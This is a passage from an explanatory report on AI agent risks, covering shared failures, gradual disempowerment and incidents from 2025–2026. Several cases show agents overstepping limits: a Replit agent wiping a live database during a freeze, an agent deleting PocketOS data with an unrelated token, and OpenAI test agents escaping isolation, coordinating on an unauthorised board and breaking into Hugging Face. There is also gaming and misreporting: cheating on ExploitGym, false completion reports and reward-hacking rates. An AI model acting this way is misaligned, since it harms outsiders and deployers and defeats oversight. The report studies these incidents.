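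The CrowdStrike outage shows how a shared failure can hit careful firms hardest, although the software was not an AI agent. The affected customers had paid for security software and let it update itself, which security experts normally encourage. Firms that had done neither were unaffected. TechTarget's *Explaining the largest IT outage in history and what's next* traces the failure to a flaw in CrowdStrike's own checks that let the bad file pass. The company withdrew the update, but many customers had already installed it.

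Something similar could happen if thousands of firms ran agents on the same model and its developer released a faulty version. The agents might keep working but all make the same new mistake, which could take longer to notice than a crash. This could happen even if no deployer were permissive, although those who let agents act without approval would probably suffer more harm before anyone intervened.

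Suppose 1,000 firms use agents from ten suppliers with equal market shares, and each supplier has a serious failure once in ten years. There is then an average of one failure a year, and each failure affects 100 firms. If all 1,000 firms instead use a single supplier with the same failure rate, a failure affects all of them at once about once a decade. The average is 100 affected firms a year in both cases. Relying on a single supplier is still worse if firms depend on one another for help. For example, a hospital can send patients elsewhere only if the other hospital's systems work.

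The harm from a shared failure depends on the size of the market as well as the supplier's share of it. A supplier with 90% of a tiny market can do less damage than one with 20% of a huge market, so slow adoption limits the harm unless the early adopters include many of the organisations that everyone else relies on.

### When agents meet other agents

Agents can also cause harm together without sharing a flaw. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025) distinguishes cases by the agents' goals. Agents with the same goal may fail to coordinate, as when two agents each assume the other has placed an urgent order. Agents with different goals may end up in a conflict that leaves both owners worse off. In a market, agents may cooperate too well, for example if sellers' agents learn to keep prices high.

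Hammond and colleagues expect agents to interact more as deployment widens. The number of possible pairs rises much faster than the number of agents, from 45 pairs among ten agents to 4,950 among 100. But most agents will never interact, so how concentrated they are in a particular place matters more than the national total. A thousand agents trading the same shares affect one another constantly, while there is little chance of interference among a thousand that each tidy one firm's files.

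The standard example is the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, when American share prices plunged and then recovered most of their losses within minutes. In the regulators' account, an investment fund had set a program to sell a very large number of futures contracts at a pace tied to trading volume, regardless of price. High-speed trading programs bought many of the contracts and quickly resold them to one another, which raised the volume and made the fund's program sell faster. One deployer chose to ignore price, but in a quieter market with fewer fast programs that choice might only have cost the fund money.

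Hammond and colleagues cite research on that crash when they warn that errors that are acceptable in isolation may compound in a network. They also point out that developers mostly test AI systems individually, so a model can pass its tests and still contribute to this kind of failure.

AI agents could become common in finance before most other industries. AISI examined more than 1,000 publicly listed connectors that let AI systems use financial tools. Between December 2024 and July 2025, a growing share of new connectors let agents carry out transactions, such as transferring assets, rather than only read data. A listing doesn't prove that anyone uses the connector, but the trend suggests that surveying typical firms would be the wrong way to look for early problems.

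Agents can also affect one another without being active at the same time. Help Net Security's *AI agent deception moves from theory to reality in UK cyber tests* (2026) reports that during AISI's cybersecurity exercise, one agent left public messages that later agents found and used.

### Harms that need everyone

Some risks don't require an accident. If agents work well and most employers use them to replace staff, unemployment may rise even if each employer supervises its agents carefully.

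Dependence also grows with use. In a representative AISI survey of 2,028 people in the UK, 33% had used AI for emotional support or social interaction in the past year, and 4% did so daily. During an outage at an AI companion service, posts on its user forum rose to more than 30 times the usual hourly number, and many described symptoms of withdrawal. These people were mostly using chatbots rather than agents, but firms that forget how to work without agents could become similarly dependent, which would make a shared failure more harmful.

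*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, describes the most far-reaching risk of this kind. They argue that economies, governments and cultures serve human interests partly because they can't function without people. Workers earn money, so businesses have a reason to make what workers want. Governments rely on taxpayers, officials and soldiers, any of whom can refuse to cooperate. Even a harmful ideology needs living followers to survive, which limits how destructive it can be.

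If AI could replace people in all these roles, that protection would weaken. Kulveit and colleagues compare the result to states that live on oil revenue, which need less from their citizens and can be less responsive to them. People might still vote and shop, but they would have less income and less ability to withhold anything firms or governments need. But each firm or government would have a reason to continue replacing people, because those that kept people in charge would fall behind competitors that didn't.

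The usual remedies could move the problem elsewhere. If a government taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, people would regain their spending power but would rely on a government that no longer needed their taxes. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies that profit from AI to use their wealth to influence politics and culture, so people who lost influence in one area would find it harder to keep it in the others.

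A reckless minority of companies can't make people lose their influence alone. If one company in a hundred replaced its entire staff with agents, the other 99 would still pay wages, and governments would still need the taxes on those wages. The minority could start the shift by undercutting its competitors, but people would lose their influence only as the competitors followed. Careful deployment wouldn't prevent this loss. According to Kulveit and colleagues, society can drift away from human interests even while each AI system does what its operators ask.

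This argument is theoretical, and its more extreme outcomes depend on AI that outperforms people at almost everything. A critique, *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), observes that such scenarios assume uninterrupted technological progress. The process might also stop if voters acted while they still had leverage, and slow adoption is reassuring because it gives them more time to do so. But some users matter more than others, since a government that automated its army and tax office would need its citizens much less, even if most private firms had no agents.

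### Risks that change class

Which group a risk belongs to depends on what models can do. In Crawley and Tanaka's example, if a better model lets 16 agents succeed 15% of the time instead of 10%, the critical size falls from 463 agents to about 90. At 20%, 16 agents are enough. A risk that only a large developer could create at first might therefore become possible for a startup, and later a hobbyist, to create, without any of them becoming more careless. Better detection would have the opposite effect, because it raises μ and therefore the success rate that agents need.

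Interaction among agents could also become a risk that needs only one deployer. When agents were expensive and unreliable, it took many firms to create a dense population of them. A single developer can now run thousands, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face all came from one company. Conversely, the risk of agents spreading might start to grow with total use, because a flaw that made a widely used model's agents likely to spread would affect every deployer of that model at once.

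Typical firms can affect how much damage a permissive deployer's agent does even when they have no effect on when it escapes. Suppose that ten permissive deployers each have a 10% chance per year of letting an agent escape, and that each escape damages 1% of all firms that use agents. If 1,000 firms use agents, we should expect one escape a year, damaging ten firms. If another 9,000 careful firms then adopt agents, we should still expect one escape a year, but it would damage 100 firms. If the number of permissive deployers also grew tenfold, we should expect ten escapes a year, each damaging 100 firms, so ten times as much adoption would cause a hundred times as much damage.

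The new adopters are targets in this example because their agents have credentials and computing power that a loose agent could use. In the AISI exercise, agents tried to make other automated AI systems carry out malicious actions, so a loose agent might also get a careful firm's agents to help it. How much adoption adds to the damage depends on how well the new adopters protect themselves. If better defences cut the share of firms that a loose agent can damage from 1% to 0.1%, the expected damage with 10,000 firms and ten permissive deployers returns to ten firms a year.

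## What happened when startups and individuals gave agents broad access?

Most of the agent accidents that became well known in 2025 and 2026 happened to small deployers, who often reported them themselves. Their accounts are detailed enough to compare what access each agent had, what it did, who bore the loss and how much anyone recovered.

### A coding agent and a live database

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software companies, was trying out Replit's coding agent, which writes programs from users' descriptions in ordinary language ("vibe coding"). The agent was working in development but also had access to the live database. Fortune (2025) reported that it wiped records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies during a "code and action freeze", when it should have changed nothing.

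The freeze seems to have consisted only of instructions to the agent. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said afterwards that the company was working on a mode in which users could plan with the agent without risking their code, which suggests that Lemkin had no such mode available. According to SFist (2025), the agent also ignored an instruction to show all proposed changes before making them.

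The loss fell on Lemkin, but it was temporary. The agent told him that a rollback, which returns a project to an earlier saved state, wouldn't work, but he then recovered the data himself. The Stack (2025) notes that Replit's documentation already described a rollback that covered database changes. Replit offered him a refund.

The case became famous partly because the agent, when Lemkin questioned it, replied that it had panicked and destroyed months of work in seconds. This reply is weak evidence of why the agent acted, because a language model produces such text to fit the question, but news reports treated it as a confession. The reply was also wrong about the damage, since the data were recoverable. Lemkin told Fortune that, in hindsight, he would have challenged the agent's claim to have deleted the database.

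### Nine seconds at PocketOS

On Friday 24 April 2026, an agent working in a practice environment accidentally wiped PocketOS's live data. The company's founder, Jer Crane, was using Cursor, a popular coding tool, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. When a credential didn't match, the agent tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data.

To do so, the agent needed a token, a string of characters that works like a password for software. According to Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, the agent found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to manage web addresses and didn't know it could also delete data. The volume held both the live database and its backups, and the agent deleted all of it in nine seconds.

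Crane and Railway disagree about who was to blame for the token's broad access. Crane says that every Railway token carried full authority and that customers had been asking for narrower ones for years. In Railway's reply, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab says that narrower tokens existed and that this one had the broadest access available, but he concedes that Railway hadn't made it obvious which kind to choose. Both sides agree that the agent had far more access than its task required.

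PocketOS's customers bore much of the loss. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect their rental cars, and the rental companies had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping the companies reconstruct bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. Some newer customers no longer had an account in the restored database, although the payment system was still billing them.

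Accounts of the recovery differ. When Crane wrote his post, about 30 hours after the deletion, he had restored a three-month-old backup, and Railway couldn't yet tell him whether it could retrieve anything newer. Abdelwahab later wrote that Railway also kept off-site copies for disasters, had recovered the database, and had the customer "back up with all their data". Crane posted on 27 April that Railway's chief executive had told him the data were recovered, and Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) describes the recovery as apparently complete. Techzine reported that PocketOS could not fully recover the past few months' data. That report matches Crane's first post and may predate the news of the recovery.

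PocketOS could not have counted on this rescue. Another Railway customer had lost a volume on 13 April, and a Railway employee replied in the forum thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026) that a deletion made this way was immediate and permanent. The cause of that deletion is unclear, and it may not have involved an agent. Railway now delays such deletions by 48 hours, according to its *Undoable volume deletes* (2026).

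Crane didn't think of himself as careless. He points out that he was using a leading model through a leading tool, with safety rules written into the project. Both his rules and Cursor's prohibited destructive actions. His best argument is that such rules are only advice to the model, and that something outside the model has to enforce them. Lemkin's freeze was also only advice to the model and needed outside enforcement.

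### Personal agents on home computers

OpenClaw, a free, open-source personal agent created by the developer Peter Steinberger, came out in November 2025 and spread quickly. Users connect it to a language model of their choice, then to their email, calendar, files and messaging apps, and it can act without waiting for a request. Ben Seri, of the security company Zafran, says in *OpenClaw is the bad boy of AI agents* (Goldman, 2026) that "the only rule is that it has no rules". Krebs on Security (2026) notes that OpenClaw is most useful with complete access to its user's digital life.

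In an early incident in February 2026, OpenClaw began bulk-deleting the email of Summer Yue, the director of safety and alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab. She had given it access to her inbox and told it to confirm before acting. Ordering it to stop from her phone didn't work, and she had to run to the computer hosting it. No one else was harmed, and Krebs on Security doesn't mention whether she got the messages back. Her job makes the case more informative, because ignorance of the risks can't explain why she relied on an instruction.

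The best-documented harm to an outsider happened the same month. An OpenClaw agent calling itself MJ Rathbun submitted a change that might have slightly sped up matplotlib, a widely used library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain the library, rejected the change, and the agent published an article of about 1,100 words attacking him by name. Willison's (2026) *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* records that the agent then replied to the rejection with a link to the article.

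The agent's anonymous operator came forward later. *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, on Shambaugh's blog, The Shamblog, quotes the operator, who called the project a "social experiment" to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. The agent had its own accounts, a blog and very little supervision. When it reported a comment, the operator usually told it to answer without asking. The operator says nobody told the agent to attack Shambaugh or reviewed the article, but the operator left it running for six days afterwards.

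As a precaution, this operator ran its agent in a sandboxed virtual machine, so the agent couldn't leak the operator's personal data. The sandbox didn't protect Shambaugh, because the agent could still publish. A deployer can therefore protect itself from an agent while leaving everyone else exposed.

The agent's article damaged Shambaugh's reputation, while the operator suffered very little because they were anonymous. The agent published an apology, but the original article stayed up. The agent's account on GitHub, the site where it had submitted the code, later went inactive.

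This may not have been an accident. Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent wrote the article without its operator's instruction or approval, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved it, and a 5% chance that a person was pretending to be an agent. Either of the last two would make this a case of deliberate misuse. The operator's statement can't settle the question because its author is anonymous and has a reason to play down their role.

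### An experiment with six agents

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) reports a small experiment on how agents behave when many people deal with them over several days, which stories like these don't show. The team ran six OpenClaw agents around the clock in February 2026, each on its own virtual machine with an email account, storage and access to the chat service Discord. The agents could run any command on their machines and rewrite their own instructions. Four used Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model, and two used Claude Opus 4.6. Twenty AI researchers then spent two weeks interacting with the agents and were encouraged to try to break them.

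Some agents harmed their owners while trying to help someone else. One agreed to keep a secret for a stranger. To get rid of an email about the secret, it wiped its own email set-up, which its owner had to reinstall. It reported that the secret was gone, but the email was still in the mailbox on the provider's website. Another gave a stranger a list of 124 emails, most of them unrelated to that person, and then the full text of nine of them. A third refused to hand over its owner's social security number but later disclosed it as part of an email, along with bank and medical details. The researchers had invented this owner, so the disclosure didn't harm a real person.

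The agents also caused problems without a hostile stranger's involvement. One kept replying to emails it had already answered because nobody had told it when to stop. When a researcher asked an agent to monitor a file, it started two background programs that would have run indefinitely, then reported that the set-up was complete. An ordinary user could cause either problem by accident and might not notice for days.

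The project's website, *Agents of Chaos* (2026), counts ten security vulnerabilities and six cases of safe behaviour. In one of the safer episodes, agents refused to hand over their configuration files. In another, an agent treated a request to arrange a meeting with its owner as suspicious and declined it, but disclosed the owner's private email address. The agents also took less initiative than the researchers expected. They mostly asked for detailed instructions, even when their owners had told them to act independently.

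The experiment shows that these failures can happen, but not how often. Shapira and colleagues say they were looking for examples and did not try to estimate failure rates. They also ignored OpenClaw's security advice to keep untrusted people away from the channels that control an agent, and they removed default restrictions from the software. Their agents are therefore a fair model of a permissive deployer's agents, but not of a cautious firm's.

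### Are established firms doing better?

Established firms also report many incidents in surveys. Enterprise Management Associates, a research firm, asked 202 technology and security leaders at large organisations about their agents. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope*, 65% had seen an agent act outside its intended scope, 29% reported a measurable impact on the organisation, and about 36% had caught a near miss before it did material harm. The last two figures add up to 65%, so more than half of the organisations whose agents acted out of scope probably suffered no real damage.

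Cequence, the security company that commissioned the survey, benefits when agents look dangerous. "Measurable impact" could mean anything from an afternoon of repairs to a serious loss. Even so, the survey doesn't fit well with the idea that large firms are careful and small ones are careless. Only 33% of respondents limited their agents to the minimum access they needed, although 94% were at least somewhat confident that they had. About 55% needed hours and manual work to contain an out-of-scope action.

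Individual cases at large companies are harder to find, and one of the few public ones is only partly comparable. ITPro's *Nine seconds was all it took* describes an incident at Meta, reported in March 2026, in which a software engineer followed an agent's advice without checking it and exposed sensitive user data to employees not authorized to see it. The agent had only given advice, so stricter limits on its own actions would not have helped. The users whose data was exposed bore the loss, which restoring a backup could not reverse.

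### What the public record leaves out

Crane publicly tagged Railway's chief executive within ten minutes, asked reporters to contact him and wrote that nothing would change unless the story got airtime. Lemkin was already posting about his experiment when it went wrong. Yue and Shambaugh also wrote about their own cases. If large companies are less forthcoming, the public record could be badly misleading.

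Suppose startups disclose one incident in ten and large firms one in a hundred. If the public record contained 90 incidents at startups and ten at large firms, startups would seem to have nine times as many. The actual totals would be 900 at startups and 1,000 at large firms. Nobody knows the true disclosure rates, but a tenfold difference would be enough to reverse this apparent ranking.

EMA's survey suggests that much of this behaviour stays private. Its 29% amounts to about 59 organisations, none of which Infosecurity Magazine names. Only seven of the 202 said they most often first heard about such behaviour from a customer or partner, so outsiders may never have noticed most of it. A researcher at the security company Check Point told ITPro that many more incidents like the one at PocketOS are happening quietly inside large organisations. This is plausible, though his company sells protection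 against such incidents.

Small deployers' accidents can also go unnoticed. *Volume Removal By Integrated AI Agent*, a post on Railway's forum by johanstivenrengifo, describes an agent that was asked to look into a connection error and then deleted the database and the disk holding its data. The account resembles Crane's, but it drew no replies. Nobody seems to have verified it, and such reports are sometimes wrong. *The railway agent WIPED my production database volume!* (danniel-porto, 2026) makes a similar complaint, but according to Railway's automated reply, the screenshots showed the changes as discarded, so the deletion had apparently never taken effect.

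Public databases can add errors. In OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), a summary labelled as AI-generated describes a 30-hour outage. Crane had said that about 30 hours had passed since the deletion, and by then his customers were already working again from the old backup.

Even a complete list of accidents would, like Kumar and colleagues' registry, lack a count of deployments. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases in which agents did damage without an attacker. Whether that is alarming depends on whether there were 2,000 deployments or 20 million. The available numbers for OpenClaw alone differ enormously. Futurism cites a security firm's count of more than 18,000 copies exposed to attack over the internet, which leaves out copies set up more safely. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, had 2.6 million registered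 agents within weeks, but one person can register many, and some of the registered agents may be people. An accident rate based on the 18,000 copies would be over 140 times as high as one based on the 2.6 million agents.

### How well does the evidence fit?

Under the least demanding definition of when agent risks begin, these cases support the view that they begin with permissive deployers. A founder's experiment produced one of the earliest widely reported accidents, in July 2025, and hobbyists gave OpenClaw free access to their computers while large companies were still deciding what to do about it. Seri expected large companies to adopt it much more slowly. Colin Shea-Blymyer, a researcher at Georgetown University, told Goldman it was good that hobbyists were going first, because everyone else could learn from them.

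The evidence is much weaker on whether the average permissive deployer has more accidents. Teleport's survey suggests that it does, but EMA's figures suggest that broad access is common among large organisations too.

The people in these stories also may not have been unusually permissive. Lemkin had declared a freeze, Crane had written safety rules and Yue had asked for confirmation. Each relied on instructions to limit the agent, as many ordinary deployers probably do. MJ Rathbun's operator was much more clearly permissive, having chosen to supervise as little as possible. That operator's agent was also the one that harmed a stranger, but a single case of uncertain origin is weak evidence.

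The losses were mostly modest and fell mainly on the deployers and their customers. In the two database cases, the owners recovered most or all of the data. None of these cases has so far met a high threshold for serious harm, such as a death or $100 million in damage. The startups and hobbyists had loose enough controls to have accidents early, but their agents had access to little that would have made those accidents disastrous.

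## Do the most permissive deployers hold the least dangerous access?

If the most permissive deployers' agents can generally access little of importance, these deployers may have most of the early accidents, but those accidents will stay small.

### Why dangerous access might come with care

There are good reasons to expect that more permissive deployers tend to have less dangerous access. A hobbyist's agent can usually reach one computer and a few accounts. An agent at a hospital, bank or grid operator could hurt thousands of people at once, but these organizations have regulators, auditors and slow purchasing departments. By June 2026, financial regulators were already seeking more information about the most advanced AI (Figueiredo, 2026, *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models*).

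Permissive deployers tend to hold less dangerous access partly because large customers ask questions before they hand over their data. A startup that wants many large customers will have to hire people who can answer those questions. One that keeps wiping databases may never grow big enough to hold anything more important.

This argument relies mostly on how such organisations treat other technologies. Size alone doesn't guarantee care with agents, since only a third of the large organisations in Enterprise Management Associates' survey limited their agents to the access they needed. A hospital that is slow to run risky agents may also be slow to defend itself against other people's. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* quotes a critic of open release who points out that a hospital can't change tactics in a week the way a ransomware gang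 can.

Even a very strong correlation can have exceptions. Suppose 900 careful deployers each have agents that can reach $50 million. Another 100 deployers are permissive, and 98 of them have agents that can reach only $100,000, but the other two have agents that can reach $50 million. The correlation between permissiveness and large access is then about −0.99, close to the minimum of −1.

Suppose, as in the earlier hazard-rate example, that a careful deployer has an incident once in 2,000 years and a permissive one once in ten, and that each incident destroys everything within reach. Each year, the careful deployers together should expect 0.45 losses of $50 million, and the two exceptions should expect 0.2. The exceptions are 0.2% of deployers but have a 31% chance of causing the first loss of that size. They shorten the expected wait for that loss from 27 months to 18.

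### Small suppliers and shared software

A small firm can have a lot of access because other organisations rely on it, as car rental companies relied on PocketOS. Before signing a contract, a hospital can question the five-person company that would schedule its appointments, but the company may answer honestly and still be wrong, since even PocketOS's founder didn't know what his own token could do.

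People who maintain free software may have even wider access and fewer checks. An agent that can publish updates to a widely used package, such as the charting library that the agent MJ Rathbun tried to change, has dangerous access even if its owner's laptop contains nothing of value.

Add-ons for the personal agent OpenClaw give some idea of how carefully people check what they publish. Users extend the agent with "skills", packaged scripts that are often written by other users. According to the law firm Baker Botts (2026), a malicious skill runs as soon as a user installs it, with all of the agent's permissions. The firm cites a Cisco scan of 31,000 agent skills that found at least one vulnerability in 26% of them.

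This suggests that many authors publish skills without much checking, although Cisco sells security products and so has a commercial interest in reporting vulnerabilities. A vulnerability is only a weakness that someone could exploit, so the finding doesn't mean that a quarter of skills have harmed anyone. An author who doesn't check may have nothing to lose from a flaw that could do a lot of harm to the people who install the skill.

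### Shadow use inside careful firms

A large organisation is more likely than a small one to employ somebody reckless. The reassuring argument leaves this out because it treats a bank or hospital as one deployer with one set of habits. If one employee in 1,000 would run an unapproved agent, an organisation with 5,000 employees has an over 99% chance of employing at least one, compared with 2% for a startup with 20 employees. A hospital can reduce this risk by controlling what its staff can install, but its size still puts it at a disadvantage.

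Such agents could grow out of unapproved AI use, which is already common. Akamai, which sells security software, reports that 47% of workplace AI conversations go through personal accounts. Another 14% use a work email address with a personal licence, which also puts them outside the employer's control. By contrast, over 90% of conversations with Copilot M365 and Gemini Enterprise go through company-managed accounts. This may be because employees use an approved tool when they have one, but it may mean very little, since companies are the main buyers of those two products.

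Most of these conversations are probably with chatbots, which limits what can go wrong. Someone who pastes a patient's letter into a chatbot may leak the letter, but the chatbot can't delete the patient's records. A browser extension with enough permissions can do more, because it can act inside websites where the employee has already logged in. According to Akamai, nearly 75% of AI extensions ask for high or critical permissions, and 42% ask for permission to run scripts, compared with 15% of extensions on average.

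Baker Botts expects employees to bring OpenClaw to work because it is useful. They can talk to it through messaging apps they already have, and it remembers earlier conversations. The firm thinks explaining the risks and offering an approved alternative may work better than a ban that employees will get around.

A shadow agent normally has no more access than the employee who runs it, so a careful firm's controls against fraud and human error also offer some protection from agents the firm doesn't know about. If a bank requires two people to approve a large payment, for example, neither an employee nor the employee's agent can make one alone. These controls work less well where an employer has relied on people being slow. A clerk who can open 100,000 records may look at 50 a day, but an agent with the clerk's password could alter all of them before anyone noticed.

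### Systems that belong to someone else

An agent doesn't need special privileges to affect outsiders. MJ Rathbun, the agent that published an attack on a volunteer's reputation, needed only ordinary internet access and its own accounts.

Agents on Moltbook, a social network for agents, have affected other people's software. Baker Botts reports that an agent founded a religion there within days of the site's launch in January 2026. Other agents could become "prophets" by running a script that changed their own configuration files. The script was harmless, but the same method could have spread a harmful one to computers with no connection to the first agent's owner. Baker Botts says the agent acted autonomously, although it is hard to rule out a person's involvement.

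To do more serious damage, an agent would usually have to get past another organisation's defences. Whether it succeeds depends on both the model and the deployer's settings. In practice, an agent's access includes everything it can break into and might try to. A better model can therefore make a hobbyist's agent more dangerous even if the hobbyist changes nothing else.

### How far behind are open-weight models?

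Hobbyists who run open-weight models might at least have weaker models than large firms, because the most capable models are closed (their developers keep the parameters private). The lag between open-weight and closed models is therefore a rough guide to when a hobbyist could have a given capability without a developer's supervision.

In May 2026 the research organisation Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The gap on its index of general capability was 8 points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of its findings, includes an October 2025 estimate of about three months.

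The latest figure is similar. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how long ago a publicly available closed model first matched an open-weight model's score. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November and 93 days behind by 3 December, because the lag grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. These figures exclude unreleased models, so the lag behind the best model in existence may be longer.

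The lag has generally been longer for hacking, the skill an agent most needs to break into systems its deployer doesn't own. In July 2026, UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, both from Chinese developers, 4 to 7 months behind the frontier. AISI had earlier measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. It warned that the July result didn't show whether open-weight models would match the large jump two closed models made in April 2026.

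GLM-5.3 seems to have closed much of that gap. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that it can build complete attacks on software by itself. They wrote this five months after their employer, Anthropic, announced what it called the first model that could do so. Anthropic competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, but an outside estimate of the lag is similar. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) ranks GLM-5.3 first among open-weight models on Epoch's index of hacking ability.

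A few months can still make a large practical difference. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint British and American test, reports that Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average in a simulated attack on a company's network, while the leading American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, but the network had no active defenders. On a separate set of 41 tasks, it never achieved the most serious kind of exploit, which lets an attacker run any code on the target. The best models achieved it on 20 tasks on average.

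The lag between open-weight and closed models delays the danger but doesn't prevent it. Once an open-weight model is good enough to cause a particular kind of damage, people can use it to do so even if closed models are better. The delay is also short compared with the time businesses take to adopt new models. By the time a cautious firm finishes a nine-month pilot of a leading model, hobbyists may already be able to download one that is just as capable.

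### What the hobbyist gains and lacks

A hobbyist who runs an open-weight model loses the developer's supervision as well as its restrictions. UK AISI explains that developers can monitor closed models, ban users, improve safeguards and withdraw a model. They permanently lose these options when they release the weights. A careless user may not mind losing the bans, but with a closed model the developer could have noticed an agent behaving strangely or withdrawn a model with a dangerous flaw.

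A developer can control an open-weight model only before it releases the weights. In August 2026, Z.ai was limiting GLM-5.3 to selected security partners, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). By late September, Fasano and colleagues were describing a release without meaningful safeguards. Licences don't restrain careless users either. TechInformed reports that the commercial conditions in Kimi K3's licence don't apply to internal use.

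Open-weight agents may also behave worse. In December 2026 Gray Swan (2026), an AI safety company, launched a public tracker of how models perform on 17 safety benchmarks. One measures reward hacking, in which a model exploits a loophole to score well without doing its task. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, which draws on TechCrunch's reporting, says that several open-weight models were among the worst. But closed models are not always safer, since Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, both closed, had rates of 51% and 63%. Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself, though it also works privately for AI developers.

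Hardware is the hobbyist's most obvious limit. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. Even heavily compressed to half a byte each, they would take up 1,400 gigabytes, and a top gaming graphics card holds about 32. In August 2025 Epoch found that models small enough for such cards matched the best models from up to a year earlier. A hobbyist who runs everything at home may therefore be about a year behind, while one who rents computing power is a few months behind.

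Renting the computers is cheap. UK AISI estimated that a long hacking test cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro at the developers' advertised prices, compared with about $85 for the closed models it matched them against. But whoever rents them out can cut the hobbyist off, which restores a little of the missing supervision.

Skill is a weaker limit than it used to be. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) describes GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 as capable of many of the coding and agent tasks that people pay Anthropic for. Users also don't have to write their own agent software, because they can use ready-made tools such as OpenClaw. Better open-weight models help defenders too. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke in.

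### Who has two of the three?

A permissive deployer is likely to cause serious harm only if its agents also run on a capable enough model and have access to something important. Many deployers already have two of these three risk factors, and some could quickly acquire the third.

| Deployer | Capable model | Dangerous access | Permissiveness | What could supply the missing part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
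| Hobbyist with a rented open-weight model | A few months behind | Usually little | Often high | A model that can break into other systems, or a popular package to maintain |
| Startup with a leading commercial model | Yes | Usually little | Often high | A contract with a large customer |
| Hospital, bank or grid operator | Available to buy | Yes | Usually low | Shadow use, or pressure to save time and money |
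| Careful supplier to large organisations | Yes | Yes | Low | One careless employee with broad access |

Startups that become suppliers seem the most likely of these to cause an early serious accident, because a contract can change a firm's access in a day, while its habits may take a year to adjust. Suppose there are 1,000 startups, 10% of them are permissive, and 2% of all startups win a large customer each year. If customers don't notice permissiveness, two permissive startups will gain dangerous access each year. If customers turn away nine in ten of the permissive ones, about one will gain it every five years. The negative correlation between permissiveness and dangerous access therefore depends partly on how well customers check their suppliers.

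Shadow use could make a careful firm permissive even faster, since an employee can install an agent in an afternoon. But the damage would usually be smaller, because few employees can reach everything their employer owns. Hobbyists are further from dangerous access, since most would need a model that can get past other people's defences and an agent that tries to. But hobbyists, unlike startups, don't need a customer's trust to get that access, and better models will keep arriving.

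AI developers that test their newest models with the restrictions off may already have all three.

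## Why did AI developers' own tests cause some of the gravest incidents of 2026?

In 2026, agents in tests run by several AI developers broke into computer systems whose owners had nothing to do with the tests. The known losses were modest, but no publicly known accident at a startup or on a hobbyist's computer involved so many agents or so much skill.

### The intrusion into Hugging Face

On 8 July 2026, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on a test called ExploitGym. Its 898 tasks require an agent to break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden code. OpenAI meant to keep the agents off the internet and isolated from one another. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) attributes most of what followed to a research model that OpenAI never planned to release, though another of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol, also took part.

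Agents got past both barriers. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board by 13 July. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

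Nobody had asked the agents to attack Hugging Face. Of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, 93% were among the 198, out of 898, that OpenAI's models had never solved. Many agents had already obtained their codes by cheating, but they reasoned that an automated scorer would check how they got them. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's scorer made no such check, so the attack gained them nothing. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, who worked on Hugging Face's analysis of the attack, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

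The agents still did damage. They ran commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, obtained some private data and credentials, and copied private test data to a public page. Hugging Face had to rebuild machines and replace credentials. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence of tampering with the company's public models. Tampering could have harmed everyone who downloaded them. Over the following week, the agents also gained full control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters, although OpenAI says its customers' data were unaffected.

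The number of agents seems to have mattered. As the attack grew, 533 agents were active on the board, and more than 90% of them soon joined it. Many acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was unethical and outside their task, while a few refused to join. Wijk and colleagues think the group achieved things that single agents of similar ability probably couldn't have, even with much more time. This fits Crawley and Tanaka's theoretical point that some dangers appear only among large numbers of agents.

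Wijk and colleagues spent only six days at OpenAI, and their remit excluded the earlier incidents during training and the later break-in at OpenAI itself. OpenAI could also remove confidential information from their report, though they say they marked the removals they consider important.

### One supplier, several developers

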